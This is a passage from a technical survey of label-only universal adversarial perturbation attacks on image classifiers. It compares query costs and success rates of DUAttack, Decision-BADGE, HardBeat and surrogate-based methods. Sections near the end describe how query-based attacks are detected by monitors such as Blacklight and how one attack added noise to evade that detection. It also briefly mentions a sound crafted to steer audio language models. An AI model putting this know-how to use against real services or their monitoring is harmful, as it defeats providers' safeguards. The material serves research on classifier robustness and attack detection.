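F(v) only estimates the fooling rate over all images. If the true rate is 10%, roughly what random noise achieves in several tests, an estimate from 256 images has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/256), or 1.9 percentage points. Reducing that error to 0.1 points would take 90,000 images. A search that improves v in small steps can't practically query that many images at every step.

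It rarely needs to, because it only has to know which of two candidates is better, and it can test both on the same images. Suppose the first candidate fools 10.5% of all images and the second 9.5%, with this overlap:

| | Second fools the image | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First fools the image** | 8.5% | 2% |
| **First does not** | 1% | 88.5% |

If each candidate is tested on a separate batch of 256 images, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of 2.7 points, and the first candidate scores higher only about 62% of the time. When both are tested on the same batch, images that both candidates fool, or that neither fools, cancel out of the difference. Only the remaining 3% of images add noise, so the standard error falls to 1.1 points and the first candidate scores higher about 77% of the time. Separate batches would have to be six times as large to match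 this.

*You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions of a universal search, one of which uses such pairs. The classifier returned confidence scores as well as labels. The paired version queried each image twice, once with a small pattern added to the current perturbation and once with it subtracted. The other version queried each image once and ranked candidates by their scores on different batches. Against a classifier of handwritten digits, 1,000 queries gave a success rate of 88.7% with pairs and 49.9% without. The two versions also used different optimisation methods, so pairing may not explain the whole gap. On ImageNet, where the paired version made twice as many queries, it did better on four networks and worse on a fifth.

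Rando, Traoré and colleagues (2025) extend this idea in *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences*. Their method estimates the gradient at a reference point using all N images and all d coordinates. At each later point, it measures slopes for a few images along a few perpendicular directions, repeats those measurements at the reference point, and uses the difference to correct the full estimate. They name universal perturbations as an application, but each reference point takes N(d + 1) evaluations, or about 3.1 million for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The method also assumes that each image's term in the sum is differentiable, so its guarantees don't carry over to labels, where each term jumps between 0 and 1.

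### Rates on unseen images

Picking the highest-scoring of many candidate perturbations overstates its fooling rate. If 1,000 candidates all had a true rate of 10%, and their sampling errors on the same 256 images were independent, the best would score about 16% by luck. It would still fool only about 10% of new images. The searcher therefore has to measure the final rate on images not used in the search, which takes more queries.

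With enough images, the problem is small. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2016) computed perturbations from 10,000 images, and the fooling rates on those images were at most 2.4 percentage points above the rates on the validation images. Smaller samples carry less information about other images, which is why GoogLeNet's fooling rate was much lower with 500 images than with 10,000.

A search that uses confidence scores can test each candidate on fewer images, because an image's score can change slightly even when its label stays the same. *Sparse-RS* (2020) uses scores to search for a universal patch, a small square that replaces part of the picture and is meant to make the classifier return a chosen label. It tested candidates on batches of only 30 training images, and its 50 by 50 patches succeeded on 70.8% of images against a VGG network.

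### Why most labels say little

A single-image search first moves to the boundary, where a short probe has roughly even odds of changing the label, so every answer is informative. A shared perturbation leaves some images far short of their boundaries and others far past them, and a small change to it changes no labels in either group.

Suppose a searcher has added a perturbation v to 256 CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The images' distances to the boundary are now spread evenly from 0.5 short of it to 0.5 past it. The searcher then queries each image twice, once with a random pattern of ±0.01 per pixel value added and once with the same pattern subtracted. If we model the boundary as flat, each pattern moves an image about 0.01 towards or away from it. The two labels will differ for about 1.6% of the images, or four of the 256. The other 504 of the 512 queries go to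 images that get the same label both times.

This is an inference from the geometry, and the even spread is an assumption. If there are fewer images than pixel values, a single perturbation v might put every image exactly on its boundary. Finding v would require the boundary normal for every image, and v would not do the same for a new batch of images.

In *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, Tao, An and colleagues (2023) similarly observe that small random changes to a universal patch hardly alter the predictions, while large ones can overshoot the best region. In the CIFAR-10 example too, longer probes would change more labels, but the searcher would learn less from them about the slope at v.

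### Accumulating steps from single images

The 2016 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoids this problem by working on one image at a time:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If x + v already has a different label from x, skip it.
3. Otherwise find the shortest extra step Δv that takes x + v across the boundary.
4. Replace v with v + Δv. If this is too long, replace it with the nearest vector within the norm limit.
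5. Go through the images repeatedly until the fooling rate on the sample reaches the target.

Step 4 scales the vector down to length ξ for the l2 norm and clips every entry to between −ξ and ξ for the l-infinity norm.

Starting each step from x + v can keep the perturbation shorter. Suppose one image crosses its boundary when v₁ reaches 1, and another when 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ reaches 1. The first image's step is (1, 0). This takes the second image 0.6 of the way to its boundary, so its extra step is only (0.24, 0.32), and the result (1.24, 0.32) has length 1.28. Adding the two images' separate shortest steps would give (1.6, 0.8), with length 1.79. The algorithm can also fail, as it does for the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) in the linear toy classifier, where each step undoes the last and v oscillates forever.

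Step 3 used DeepFool, which needs gradients, but nothing else in the algorithm does. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes it as a meta-procedure that runs a per-image attack in a loop, and later versions have put other gradient-based attacks in DeepFool's place. A label-only search could go there too. With 500 images, five passes and 1,000 queries per search, it would take

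500 × 5 × 1,000 = 2.5 million queries,

or about $3,750 and 23 hours at Google's prices and default quota. Skipping images that v already fools would reduce this somewhat.

The figure is a calculation and is probably optimistic. DeepFool's steps on ImageNet are about 0.2 long on the 0 to 1 scale, while HopSkipJumpAttack's perturbations after 1,000 queries are typically longer than the limit for the whole universal perturbation. Each new step would therefore be mostly noise and would outweigh the contributions of earlier images. Searches of 20,000 queries would give much shorter steps but raise the total to 50 million queries. CIFAR-10 looks more promising, since the typical perturbation after 1,000 queries is about a quarter of the maximum length that an l-infinity limit of 10 allows.

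Even there, the assumed run's limit of 2,500 updates to v may be far too low. When Yu and colleagues ran the original gradient-based method on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images, it made between 372,000 and 631,000 updates, depending on the network. On ResNet-18, it made 442,000 updates and reached a success rate of 74%. At 1,000 queries per update, that would take 442 million queries.

### Extracting a common direction

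A searcher could instead estimate the boundary's normal at many images and look for a direction the normals share. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, tested this with gradients. They computed an attack direction for each of 64 ImageNet images, scaled each to length 1 and stacked them as the rows of a matrix. They used the matrix's top singular vector, the direction that lines up best with all the rows, as the universal perturbation.

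The table compares this vector, computed from DeepFool directions, with the 2016 algorithm's output on the same 64 images. The columns give the perturbation's l2 norm as a share of the average image's norm, and the cells give fooling rates on the validation set.

| Network | Method | 4% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Top singular vector | 12% | 20% | 37% |
| VGG16 | 2016 algorithm | 11% | 20% | 36% |
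| VGG19 | Top singular vector | 11% | 19% | 33% |
| VGG19 | 2016 algorithm | 11% | 19% | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | Top singular vector | 10% | 17% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | 2016 algorithm | 9% | 16% | 28% |

Both methods perform equally poorly here. The 2016 limit on the norm was also 4%, at which random noise already fooled 10% of images on CaffeNet. The singular vector did no better with samples of 128 or 1,024 images than with 64. The 2016 algorithm does benefit from more images. With 10,000, it fooled VGG-16 on over 90% of the validation set at about the same relative norm. One common direction evidently captures too little of what the boundaries share. Even a random mixture of the top 100 directions did much better on CaffeNet in 2016.

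Kamath and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the fooling rate drops when one perturbation replaces the per-image ones. Let λ be the average squared cosine between the common direction and the per-image directions. If the perturbation along the common direction is 1/δ times as long as the longest per-image one, its fooling rate is at most (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²) below that of the per-image attack. With λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the perturbation is twice as long as the longest per-image one, and its fooling rate is at most about 13 percentage points lower.

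As stated, however, the theorem can't be right for a single fixed vector. In a two-class linear classifier λ is 1, so the theorem would imply that one vector fools every point, which is impossible. The proof only establishes a universal direction, and the sign of the perturbation along it may differ from one image to the next.

With labels alone, most of the queries go to estimating the normals. By the alignment formula, estimating 64 ImageNet normals to a cosine of 0.5 with the true ones would take about 5 million queries. If the normals share a component with the same sign everywhere, cruder estimates would be enough, because their errors are independent and average out across images. The accuracy then depends on the total number of labels. By calculation, finding the direction of a shared component of size c to a cosine of 0.5 would take about 79,000/c² labels on ImageNet. This is 2 million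 for c = 0.2, but 126 million for c = 0.025, the value that was just enough to explain the 2016 results in the flat model.

The nearest thing to a label-only test comes from work on universal patches. HardBeat, the method of Tao, An and colleagues, adds random changes to the patch on each image, records which ones produce the target label, and averages them into a direction for that image. A plain average of these directions across images works badly because they largely cancel, so HardBeat gives more weight to images on which the changes have started to work and less to images the patch already fools. It also returns to earlier successful patches, or to mixtures of two of them. For patches meant to make a classifier label CIFAR-10 cats as dogs, the weighting raised the success rate from 20.9% to 80.1%.

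Tao, An and colleagues also adapted HopSkipJumpAttack to many images as a baseline. They tested all 90 pairs of source and target class on a ResNet-18, using 50,000 queries, 100 images from one class and a patch covering 4.79% of the picture. The adapted HopSkipJumpAttack passed a 50% success rate for seven pairs and 90% for none, while HardBeat passed 50% for 25 pairs and 90% for seven. A normal estimate built for one image can therefore be adapted to many, but the method has to change, and even HardBeat did not pass 50% for most pairs. Patches also differ from small perturbations because pixels inside the square can take any value.

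### Optimising the fooling rate directly

The remaining option is to increase the fooling rate directly and ignore individual boundaries. A simple version draws a random pattern u, measures F at v + βu and v − βu on the same batch, and moves towards whichever fools more images. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* keeps the better of two candidates, and Yu and colleagues scale the step by the difference between their fooling rates. Both searches use only labels and have been run on real networks, so this option has the best evidence.

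Each comparison with 256 images takes 512 queries and is often wrong, but errors in successive steps tend to average out, so batches can be fairly small. With about 200,000 updates on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues reached 83.4% with batches of 32 images and 87.7% with batches of 256, which took eight times as many queries.

### A ray distance for a set of images

Hogan and Kailkhura, in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (2018), turn the problem round. Instead of fixing the norm and raising the fooling rate, they fix the rate and shrink the norm. For a direction θ and a required share p of images, they define

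h(θ, p) = the smallest λ > 0 at which adding λθ/‖θ‖ changes the label with probability at least p.

This distance extends Opt's ray distance from one image to a set of images. It usually changes smoothly with the direction θ, whereas the fooling rate at a fixed norm changes in steps of 1/N, where N is the number of images.

Their first version for a finite sample requires all N images to change label at the same length. The search measures this length in the same way as Opt. Hogan and Kailkhura say only that this version "turns out to be difficult to minimize". The geometry suggests a stronger reason, which is that there may be nothing to find. In the toy classifier, for example, no vector changes the labels of both (1, 1) and (2, 2). With ten classes, a very long perturbation may drown out the images and give them all one label, and images that had this label from the start then keep it.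 Their implementation uses two substitutes:

- **NormAttack** measures a separate ray distance for each image and minimises the norm of the list of distances.
- **ProbAttack** minimises the length at which at least a share p of the sample images change label.

The best direction can differ between the two. Suppose at least two of three images must be fooled, and each image stays misclassified once it crosses its boundary.

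| Ray distances | All three fooled at | NormAttack (l2 norm) | ProbAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 6 | 6 | 6.4 | 2 |
| 3, 3 and 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 3 |
| 1, 1 and none | Never | Infinite | 1 |

ProbAttack ranks the last direction highest because the image that never crosses does not rule that direction out. In NormAttack, a single such image makes the norm infinite, so a practical version presumably needs to cap the distances. However, every image provides information in NormAttack, whereas a slight turn of θ changes ProbAttack's value only through the images that cross right at the threshold. ProbAttack thus has the earlier problem of uninformative labels in another form.

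Both variants estimate the gradient from random directions, as Opt does, but use the new objective instead of a single image's ray distance. Each estimate compares the objective at θ with its value in one slightly different direction. Opt averages 20 such estimates per step, whereas this search uses one. If finding a distance takes ten trial lengths and the sample has 100 images, measuring the objective once takes about 1,000 queries, and each step takes about 2,000.

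Hogan and Kailkhura tested the method on CIFAR-10, against a small convolutional network with 82.5% accuracy. They scaled the resulting perturbations to various lengths, added them to 1,000 random images, and counted how many labels changed. NormAttack reached a high fooling rate with small distortions, which shows that labels can be enough to find a universal perturbation. The paper does not give the number of queries or the size of the sample used in the search, so the test does not show how many labels are needed.

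The maximum success rate is also unclear. The text reports 100% for larger perturbations, but the figure caption calls 90% optimal, on the grounds that a classifier guessing at random among ten classes is right 10% of the time. With a nonlinear network, a perturbation could in principle move every image to another class, so 90% is not a strict ceiling. But if a large perturbation sends every image to one label, as universal perturbations tend to do, the rate on a balanced sample cannot exceed 90%. The 100% figure would then need another explanation, which the paper does not give.

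## How well do label-only universal searches work, and what do they cost?

*Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* showed in 2018 that labels can be enough to find a universal perturbation, but left open how many labels this takes. Two later papers give enough detail to calculate the number of queries in their main experiments, which was about one million for DUAttack (2020) and about 80 million for Decision-BADGE (2023). Both methods raise the fooling rate directly, by testing small changes to the shared perturbation on many images.

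### DUAttack builds a perturbation from stripes

The early layers of convolutional networks respond strongly to stripes, so a striped pattern is a reasonable guess at what will disturb them. DUAttack, the method in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, therefore changes the perturbation one diagonal line at a time:

1. Pick a random diagonal line of pixels in one colour channel. In a 224 by 224 picture, this is 224 of the 150,528 values.
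2. Make two candidates by adding a small amount along the line and by subtracting it. Each candidate also includes a momentum term, which is 0.9 times the sum of the changes kept so far. Its purpose is to stop later changes from cancelling earlier ones.
3. Scale the candidates to respect the norm limit.
4. Add each candidate to all the sample images and keep the one that changes more labels.

For ImageNet, the researchers used 500 sample images and 1,000 iterations. They don't report a query count, but testing two candidates on all 500 images in each iteration would take one million queries. At Google's prices and default quota, that would cost about $1,500 and take a little over nine hours.

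The table gives fooling rates for perturbations with an l2 norm of about 3,900 to 4,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, or roughly 10 per pixel value. The right-hand column repeats the rates of the 2016 white-box algorithm at an l-infinity norm of 10, which allows an l2 norm of at most 3,880.

| Network | DUAttack, 500 images | 2016 algorithm, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 77.4% | 78.3% |
| VGG19 | 65.1% | 77.8% |
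| ResNet-50 | 40.9% | Not tested |
| GoogLeNet | 34.6% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 32.8% | Not tested |

The two columns are only roughly comparable. DUAttack's rates cover 10,000 validation images not used in the search, and count only those the network classified correctly beforehand. The 2016 rates cover all 50,000 validation images. DUAttack also doesn't limit how much a single pixel value can change, so some can change by much more than 10.

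DUAttack works best on VGG16, by a wide margin. On ResNet-50, its search evidently fell well short of the best available perturbation, because the perturbation computed on VGG16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often (43.1%) than the one computed on ResNet-50 itself.

With the same 500 images, the 2016 algorithm fooled VGG16 on only 57.8% of images, even though it used gradients. This result reflects the older algorithm's need for many images more than the value of labels. DUAttack works much better with small samples. With 32 images, it fooled VGG16 on more than half of the validation images, at a norm below 4,000. If that search also ran for 1,000 iterations, it took 64,000 queries, which would cost about $95.

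The stripes may explain part of this, but the evidence is weak. The researchers attacked a handwritten-digit classifier they had set up on Microsoft's Azure service, and compared three ways of choosing the changes. Random changes fooled it on 44.9% of images, a standard evolutionary method on 68.4%, and stripes with momentum on 83.1%, all at similar norms. The researchers tested stripes and momentum only together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

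### Decision-BADGE measures accuracy on a batch

Decision-BADGE changes every pixel value at once. Yu and colleagues start from a perturbation p of zero and repeat the following steps.

1. Take a batch of 256 images and draw a random pattern u, in which every entry is +0.01 or −0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale.
2. Query each image with p + u added, and again with p − u added.
3. For each version, work out the accuracy, meaning the share of labels that are correct.
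4. Move p along u towards the version with the lower accuracy. The greater the difference, the longer the step.
5. Scale p to respect the norm limit.

Suppose the network labels 100 of the 256 images correctly with p + u and 104 with p − u. Accuracy is 1.6 percentage points lower with p + u, so p moves in the direction of u. This way of estimating a slope is called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It needs only two measurements per step, however many pixel values there are, but each step follows a random pattern and is mostly noise.

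Yu and colleagues combine SPSA with Adam, a standard method that adjusts step sizes using running averages of past slopes. In their algorithm as printed, Adam averages only the accuracy difference, which is a single number per step. It therefore lengthens a step when the difference is large compared with recent ones, but the averages don't record which directions worked. In 20 runs on a small vision transformer, this combination had the highest and most stable success rates of the five they compared.

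The tests of the method used CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The search used the 50,000 training images. The success rate is the share of all perturbed test images whose labels changed. The noise in the table has the same l2 norm as the optimised perturbations.

| Network | Accuracy before | Random noise | 2016 algorithm | DUAttack | Decision-BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
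| ResNet-18 | 95.48% | 10.53% | 73.99% | 85.10% | 85.88% |
| VGG19 | 93.86% | 10.13% | 29.36% | 59.60% | 63.53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.61% | 24.11% | 71.54% | 82.49% | 88.06% |
| ViT-T | 62.45% | 7.02% | 48.31% | 36.19% | 57.67% |
| Swin-T | 77.59% | 10.98% | 30.91% | 42.66% | 65.70% |

Labels alone are enough to do far better than noise. Whether Decision-BADGE beats DUAttack depends on the network. On ResNet-18 the gap is 0.8 points, which is less than the variation in Decision-BADGE's own rate, from 85.9% to 87.7%, across the paper's experiments with the same limit, batch size and loss function. The gaps on the two transformers are over 20 points, but both were poor classifiers, so the result may not carry over to better-trained ones. Decision-BADGE's perturbations were also smaller overall, with l2 norms between 399 and 428, compared with 536 to 554 for DUAttack. The limit allows a norm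 of at most 554.

Yu and colleagues describe their success rates as "white-box level", but their only universal white-box baseline is the 2016 algorithm (published in 2017). Gradient-based methods have improved a lot since then, and one from 2025 roughly doubled the 2016 algorithm's fooling rate on AlexNet.

The paper also reports that Decision-BADGE beat SimBA, which uses confidence scores and fits a separate perturbation to each image. A per-image search could use the universal perturbation if nothing better exists, so SimBA's lower rate, 78.25% on ResNet-18, must be due to how it was run. In the DUAttack paper, SimBA succeeded on 98.4% of CIFAR-10 images against VGG16.

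### How close are these results to the maximum?

Several of the CIFAR-10 fooling rates are close to 90%, the maximum for a perturbation that sends every image to one label. Raising the l-infinity limit from 10 to 13 increased the rate for ResNet-18 only from 87.0% to 88.4%. The limit mattered much more for VGG19, whose rate was 38.6% at a limit of 7, 68.9% at 10 and 84.8% at 13. Handwritten digits, which have very high contrast, needed far larger changes. Perturbations fooled a small network on 0.4% of the digits at a limit of 10 and on 87.5% at a limit of 99.

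The paper's targeted results suggest that VGG19 is less robust at a limit of 10 than it looks. Yu and colleagues found a perturbation that makes VGG19 return "ship" for 98.3% of images. Only about a tenth of the test images are ships, so this perturbation must have changed roughly 88% of the labels. The untargeted search could have found the same perturbation, but it stopped at 63.5%. Targeted searches failed too, such as the search for "deer" on ResNet-18, which ended at 10.0%, about the share of images that show deer.

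This is what one would expect of a search that can get stuck, yet the paper offers a proof that its loss function is convex. A convex function has no false minima, so a downhill search cannot settle in the wrong place. The loss for one image is

L(y₁, y₂) = (1/K) Σ max(0, y₁ᵢ + y₂ᵢ − 1),

where K is the number of classes, and y₁ and y₂ represent the returned label and the correct one. Each is a list with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere, so the sum is 1 if the labels agree and 0 if they don't. As a function of these lists, the loss is indeed convex.

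The search, however, adjusts the perturbation, and the labels change abruptly as it does. For example, if the perturbation is described by a single number p and an image's label stays correct only while p is between −1 and 1, the loss is zero at p = −2 and p = 2 but positive at p = 0, which is impossible for a convex function. The slope of the loss is also zero almost everywhere. Averaging over a batch smooths out the jumps but does not make the function convex. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that Decision-BADGE finds the best perturbation.

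### Larger batches or more queries?

Yu and colleagues varied the batch size on ResNet-18 while keeping the number of updates at about 200,000. Their table gives success rates and computing times. The query counts here are calculated at two queries per image.

| Batch size | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 million | 21.03% |
| 32 | 12.8 million | 83.39% |
| 64 | 25.6 million | 86.97% |
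| 128 | 51.1 million | 85.99% |
| 256 | 102.3 million | 87.71% |
| 512 | 204.7 million | 87.40% |

The search with batches of 32 used 32 times as many queries as the one-image search, so the jump from 21% to 83% may not be due to batching alone. A fair test would give both searches the same number of queries, allowing the one-image version to make 6.4 million updates, but nobody has reported that test. The table does show that batches above 64 are a poor use of queries, since the rates beyond that size differ by less than two percentage points and do not rise steadily. Yu and colleagues chose a batch size of 256 by weighing success against computing time, and they leave the search for universal perturbations with few queries to future work.

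On ResNet-18, the same method reached 87.2% with only labels and 88.2% with full confidence scores and a loss suited to them, a surprisingly small difference. Both figures are close to 90%, which leaves little room for a difference to appear, so scores might help more on a network like VGG19 or with a smaller query budget.

### HardBeat and patches

HardBeat, the patch search by Tao and colleagues, works with 50,000 queries, 1,600 times fewer than Decision-BADGE's 80 million. But it solves a different problem, since it searches for a 7-by-7-pixel patch on a CIFAR-10 image rather than a small change to the whole image.

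A norm limit restricts how far each pixel value can change, while a patch limit restricts how many can change. An l-infinity limit of 10 lets all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by up to 10, giving an l2 norm of at most 554. The patch affects only 147 values, but if they change by 100 each, the l2 norm is 1,212. The patch is plainly visible, but the search has only about a twentieth as many numbers to choose.

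"Universal" also has a narrower meaning here, because each HardBeat patch only has to make the classifier give one chosen label to images from one chosen class. Covering ten classes would take ten patches and 500,000 queries, and many of the patches would fail. Tao and colleagues tested all 90 pairs of classes on each of six networks, trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers or another ten-class set of photographs. HardBeat's success rate passed 50% for 174 of these 540 pairs and 90% for 41. HopSkipJumpAttack, adapted to many images, passed 50% for 55 pairs and 90% for four.

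Adding sample images helped HardBeat much more than the adapted HopSkipJumpAttack. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, going from ten sample images to 100 raised the number of pairs above 50% from 12 to 25 for HardBeat, but only from six to seven for the adapted HopSkipJumpAttack. HardBeat's weighted average could use the extra images, while HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate of the boundary's normal, which was designed for one image, gained almost nothing from them.

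Some patches need far fewer than 50,000 queries. Tao and colleagues also attacked models they had trained on two commercial platforms, Azure and Clarifai, with ten sample images and 240 queries per pair. HardBeat's average success rate was 74% on both. These tests covered only ten pairs per platform. The pairs were probably easier than most, because the adapted HopSkipJumpAttack also reached 60% and 53% on them.

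### When does a universal search pay for itself?

A universal perturbation needs no further queries once found, so a universal search that takes Q queries uses fewer queries in total than separate searches of q queries per image when there are more than Q/q images.

Decision-BADGE made 156,000 updates in its main experiment, with 256 images and two labels per image:

156,000 × 256 × 2 ≈ 80 million queries.

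Eighty million queries would be enough for per-image searches on 80,000 images at 1,000 queries each, which is more images than CIFAR-10 contains. On a service with Google's prices and default quota, those queries would cost about $82,000 and take a month. Other universal searches start to save queries over per-image searches at a much smaller number of images.

| Universal search | Result | Queries | Break-even, at 1,000 queries per image |
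|---|---|---|---|
| DUAttack, 32 images | Over 50% on VGG16, ImageNet | 64,000 | 64 images |
| DUAttack, 500 images | 77.4% on VGG16, ImageNet | 1 million | 1,000 images |
| Decision-BADGE, batches of 32 | 83.4% on ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12.8 million | 12,800 images |
| Decision-BADGE, main experiment | 85.9% on ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80 million | 80,000 images |

The 80 million queries come from one experiment that made no attempt to limit them, so they don't show how many a universal perturbation needs. DUAttack's figures are just as unrepresentative, but they make the search look easier than it usually is, because they come from VGG16, the easiest of its five networks to fool.

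The break-even point also does not account for differences in the perturbations' size and success rate. HopSkipJumpAttack's median perturbation on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries had an l2 norm of 0.56 on the 0 to 1 scale. Decision-BADGE's perturbation for ResNet-18 has a norm of 409 on the 0 to 255 scale, or 1.6 on the 0 to 1 scale. It is nearly three times as large and still fails on one image in seven.

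ResNet-50 on ImageNet allows a closer comparison, since the per-image and universal attacks permit changes of similar size. ADBA, a per-image search with an l-infinity limit of 12.75 on the 0 to 255 scale, fooled it on 99.1% of images and needed 794 queries on average when it succeeded. A million queries would cover about 1,100 images, counting the full query budget spent on each failure. DUAttack's perturbation works on 40.9% of images, so it would have to be added to about 2,800 images to fool as many. With DPAttack, a newer per-image search that averages 180 queries, that number would rise to over 13,000 images.

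### What monitoring does to query counts

All these figures assume that the service answers every query. A provider that watches for suspicious traffic may refuse some, so the number of labels received could be much lower than the number of queries sent.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) detects per-image searches, which must submit many near-copies of one picture. On ImageNet, consecutive queries from three attacks were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary pictures. Blacklight rounds the pixel values to remove tiny changes, then cuts the picture into short overlapping strips. It converts each strip into a one-way hash and stores 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. The service rejects a new picture if it shares too many hashes with an earlier one.

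Blacklight usually detected an attack within two to six queries. Boundary Attack took longer to detect, up to 40 queries on average, because it starts from a different picture. On handwritten digits, Blacklight flagged 98.3% of HopSkipJumpAttack's queries. If a searcher kept going and received labels for only the remaining 1.7%, collecting 1,000 labels would take about 59,000 queries. In the tests, no attack succeeded when the service rejected every flagged query.

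Universal searches can be harder to detect because the searcher may use a different picture for each query, and this variety also helps the perturbation generalise. When Tao and colleagues ran HardBeat against Blacklight with 240 queries per pair, they instead kept the same sample pictures and added random noise to avoid detection. Blacklight flagged 0.2% of the queries, and the average success rate was 70%. This short test does not establish what would happen over 50,000 queries.

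The searches in the DUAttack and Decision-BADGE papers would probably be easier to catch as they stand. DUAttack submits each of its 500 images 2,000 times, and Decision-BADGE submits each of its 50,000 about 1,600 times. The two versions of an image in one Decision-BADGE update differ by only about 5 out of 255 in each pixel value. Neither paper tested this kind of detection, so this is an inference from how Blacklight works.

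According to Lee and colleagues, similarity alone is an imperfect signal because attackers can disguise near-copies, and lowering the threshold to catch them will flag more innocent users. Their detector also checks how the model's confidence scores change over time. A searcher chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores follow a pattern, which the scores for ordinary video frames should not. With this check, the false alarm rate on mixed traffic was about 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector. The attacks they list (Boundary Attack, HopSkipJumpAttack, SimBA and Square Attack) all search for a perturbation for one image at a time, so the results don't show how well the check would work on a universal search.

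Some researchers have started to weight queries by cost instead of just counting them. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) assumes that some queries cost more than others, and its estimator of the boundary's direction takes the higher cost as an input. A search that minimises total cost can therefore differ from one that minimises the number of queries.

### Work since 2025

Recent label-only research has mostly focused on single images. Examples include ARS-OPT (Xu and colleagues), DPAttack (Liu and colleagues) and *TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025). *TtBA* combines the current direction with the boundary's normal and uses binary search to set the weight between them.

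Recent universal attacks tend to use more than labels. Rando and colleagues looked for perturbations that work on all handwritten digits of one class. They minimised the classifier's confidence because they consider the number of misclassified images unsuitable for optimisation. Decision-BADGE optimises that number directly and succeeds, but it uses batches of images and tens of millions of queries.

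The same holds for inputs other than images:

- **Voice control:** *DUAP* (2026) computes one sound that interferes with both speech recognition and speaker recognition. It relies on surrogate models.
- **Audio language models:** *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) optimises one sound that makes a model behave in a chosen way. The attacker needs gradients from the part of the model that encodes the audio.
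- **Radio transmitters:** *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) targets networks that recognise a device by its signal. It runs the 2016 algorithm, with DeepFool inside, on a surrogate.

The word "universal" in a title can also mislead. In *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Huang, Zhou and colleagues use it to mean that their method accepts any numerical input. The method uses only labels, and they apply it to both images and time series. Its basic version fits each perturbation to one input. A second version trains a network to produce a new perturbation for each image. This version fooled a small CIFAR-10 network on about 50% of images. Like a universal perturbation, it needs no more queries after the preparation stage, but its perturbations still depend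 on the image.

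## Can surrogate models or simple patterns replace most of the queries?

Decision-BADGE used tens of millions of labels to adjust thousands of pixel values. An attacker can avoid most of this work by computing the perturbation on another network, or by searching only among patterns described by a few numbers.

### Computing the perturbation on a surrogate

A universal perturbation computed on one network often works on others, probably because their boundaries share some sensitive directions. An attacker with a surrogate may therefore not need to query the target at all.

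However, the perturbation may fit the surrogate too closely. DM-UAP, introduced in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, counters this by varying the surrogate during the search. For each batch of 125 training images, it takes ten steps that slightly change the surrogate's weights, then ten that change the images, both to make the surrogate classify the batch more confidently. It then updates the perturbation in the direction that most increases the surrogate's errors. The allowed changes to weights and images grow over 20 passes, which makes the task gradually harder.

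PSP-UAP, which Lee, Song and Son (2025) describe in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, uses no photographs. It adds the unfinished perturbation to random noise, cuts out ten random regions and enlarges each to full size. These crops can stand in for photographs because a network classifies different parts of a universal perturbation as different objects. For example, DenseNet-121 labelled one perturbation "safe" but labelled crops from it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". The method rotates, rescales or shuffles the crops, then changes the perturbation to increase activity in the surrogate's convolutional layers. It gives the most weight to the crops that the perturbation has so far affected least.

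Both papers used an l-infinity limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale and the same five older convolutional networks. The table gives fooling rates on the ImageNet validation images, first for the surrogate and then averaged over the other four networks. DM-UAP used 10,000 training images.

| Surrogate | DM-UAP, surrogate | DM-UAP, other four | PSP-UAP, surrogate | PSP-UAP, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
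| AlexNet | 97.2% | 56.0% | 91.8% | 66.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 93.3% | 69.1% | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| VGG16 | 98.4% | 62.7% | 96.3% | 70.5% |
| VGG19 | 97.8% | 65.2% | 94.7% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 92.9% | 68.5% | 85.7% | 77.7% |

Lee and colleagues quote the 70.1% for GoogLeNet, and the average over all 20 pairs of networks is almost the same, at 70.4%, compared with 64.3% for DM-UAP. Real photographs helped on the surrogate but not on the other networks, perhaps because PSP-UAP disturbs general image features instead of particular classifications. Results also vary widely between pairs. PSP-UAP's perturbation from VGG16 fooled the closely related VGG19 on 92.6% of images, but AlexNet on only 50.4%.

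These rates don't carry over to all newer networks. Lee and colleagues also tried ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network, and DeiT3, a transformer. The perturbation from ConvNeXt-B fooled the five older networks on 59.5% of images on average, but it fooled DeiT3 on only 13.9%, little more than random noise does in many tests. A perturbation made with DeiT3 as the surrogate fooled DeiT3 itself on only 9.5% of images.

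PSP-UAP's failure on the surrogate itself points to its objective, which Lee and colleagues designed for convolutional networks. They suggest that universal attacks in general transfer poorly to transformers, but poor transfer can't explain a failure on the surrogate. DM-UAP could use transformers as surrogates, and its perturbations from four of them fooled the five older networks on 39.5% to 54.6% of images.

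### What transfer tests take for granted

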